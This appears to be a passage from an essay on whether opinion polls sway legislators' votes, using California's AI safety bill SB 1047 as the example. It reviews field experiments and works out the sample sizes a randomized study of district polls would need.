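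The team also used a list experiment to test whether campaign donations affected aides' views, which few would admit if asked directly. In a list experiment, researchers show people several statements and ask only how many are true of them. A random half also see a sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people for whom it is true. By this method, about 45% of aides had changed their opinion of a bill after a group gave their boss a campaign contribution. This estimate must be very imprecise, because with about 50 aides in each group and counts that typically vary by one statement, its margin of error would be close to ±40 points.

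These findings suggest that a group with an interest in a bill can still influence how staff see public opinion. They don't show how staff treat a poll when they know who paid for it. Researchers could test this by giving legislators the same result attributed to different clients, but none of these studies did. Kalla and Porter's experience suggests that a neutral source isn't enough to get attention. An advocacy group with a lobbyist at the legislature may get its polls read more often than a professor would, even if readers trust those polls less.

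### How the polls on AI bills compare

Only one of these experiments involved AI policy, and it measured attention rather than votes. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff partnered with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and others received only background on the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on a fact sheet or story, and who signed up for or attended a webinar.

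Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with emails that gave only the organisation's background, about as much as expert information did, according to an excerpt from the researchers' account in The Living Library. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The 30% is a relative increase, so if 10% of offices would have responded without a story, a story would raise that to 13%. The researchers didn't test a poll in the emails, and someone who attends a webinar on AI may still vote against the next AI bill. But the result suggests that advocates shouldn't assume numbers are the best way to get a legislator's attention.

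The polls on SB 1047 differed from the New Mexico survey in several ways that probably made them less influential:

| | New Mexico survey, 2008 | Polls on SB 1047, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose opinion | Each legislator's own district | California as a whole, or the whole country |
| Who ran or paid for it | Academics | Mostly groups that wanted the bill to pass or fail |
| How lawmakers got it | Researchers gave members their own results | Press releases, news stories and some direct contact |
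| Rival results | None reported | 28% support in the Chamber poll |
| Who made the final decision studied | Legislators | The governor |

Legislators may care most about the missing district figures. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, for example, found that support for limits on carbon dioxide ranged from 50% to 82% across the constituencies in their study. A member of the California Assembly who heard that 65% of Californians supported SB 1047 could reasonably wonder whether that was true in Fresno. It probably was in most districts, since even Republicans favored the bill in AIPI's polls, but nobody published the district figures.

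AIPI's joint poll with Dean Ball might have helped legislators decide which of the rival results to believe, but it came after the last floor vote.

The low salience of AI safety bills is harder to interpret, because the New Mexico proposals weren't prominent either. Kalla describes that experiment as covering one low-salience issue in one state. A legislator who knows little about voters' views on an obscure bill can learn a lot from a poll, but also has less reason to fear those voters. The New Mexico result suggests that what legislators learn can outweigh their weaker fear of voters, at least when nobody is lobbying hard on the other side.

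Advocates might influence lawmakers more through supporters' phone calls than through polls. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents changed how legislators voted. Unlike a statewide percentage, a call shows that someone in the district cares enough to contact the office.

Governor Newsom, by contrast, represented the whole state, so a California poll covered his constituents. But a governor can commission private polls, so a published survey may add little to what he knows. None of these experiments included a governor, and an experiment on governors would be nearly impossible to run. If governors normally signed half of such bills, detecting a 20-point effect would take about 200 decisions by the formula above, but governors made only four on the state bills compared earlier, over almost two years.

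### A study that could measure the effect

A study of legislators is more practical. A university team could survey voters shortly before a floor vote, once the bill's text was nearly final. Supporters and opponents of the bill would agree on the survey's description and arguments, as Colson and Ball did in the joint poll. Matching Butler and Nickerson's sample size per district would take about 12,000 interviews across California's 80 Assembly districts.

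Kalla and Porter used a cheaper method, multilevel regression and poststratification. Researchers model how opinion varies with characteristics such as age, education and location, then apply the model to census data on each district's residents. One set of estimates for congressional districts came within about seven points of separate local polls.

The study could then proceed as follows:

1. Researchers ask each member to guess how many voters in the district support the bill, so that they can tell later whether the result was news.
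2. They pair members of the same party who have similar districts and voted the same way in committee or on earlier AI bills.
3. They choose one member of each pair at random to receive the district's result on the bill. The other gets a result on an unrelated subject.
4. They deliver both in person a few days before the vote, and publish nothing until it is over.
5. They compare the recorded votes, counting a member who didn't vote as a no.

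Personal delivery is essential because an effect on votes is hard to detect when few members read the result. If reading it made a member 20 percentage points more likely to vote yes, but only 11% read it, the share in Kalla and Porter's first experiment, the treatment and control groups would differ by 2.2 points. Detecting that difference would take more than 15,000 legislators, about twice the number of offices that Schiff and Schiff emailed.

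Even with perfect delivery, one legislature is too small. In the Assembly, 60% of members voted for SB 1047. With 40 members in each group, the smallest effect that researchers could reliably detect is:

2.8 × √(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/40 + 1/40)) ≈ 0.31

For an experiment in the Assembly alone to detect an effect, the poll would have to raise support from 60% to about 91%, changing the votes of roughly three-quarters of the members who wouldn't otherwise have voted yes. Including the Senate would lower the smallest detectable effect to about 24 points. If party and past votes explained half of the variation in members' votes, these thresholds would fall to about 22 points for the Assembly alone and 17 for both chambers.

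A much smaller effect could decide a bill. SB 1047 would have failed in the Assembly if it had lost eight votes, or ten percentage points. An experiment in that chamber would probably miss an effect of that size, because detecting it would take about 750 legislators, or half as many if researchers could predict votes as well as assumed above. Researchers would have to run the same study in several states with similar bills, which is becoming more feasible as states copy one another's laws.

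They could also study many bills in one legislature. Adam Zelizer did this with policy briefings in a Southern state, as he explained in the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He prepared briefings on 16 bills, met about 75 legislators, and briefed each of them on four bills chosen at random. He could then compare each legislator's positions on the bills they were briefed on with their positions on the others.

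With 80 Assembly members and 16 technology bills, the same approach would yield 320 votes by members who had seen a district poll and 960 by members who hadn't. If every vote were independent, the smallest detectable effect would fall to about nine points. But each member's votes are related, so the true figure would depend on how well comparing votes by the same member accounted for this. The experiment would measure how much district polls affect votes on technology bills in general. The effect on a frontier safety bill could differ, especially if companies lobbied against it as hard as they did against SB 1047.
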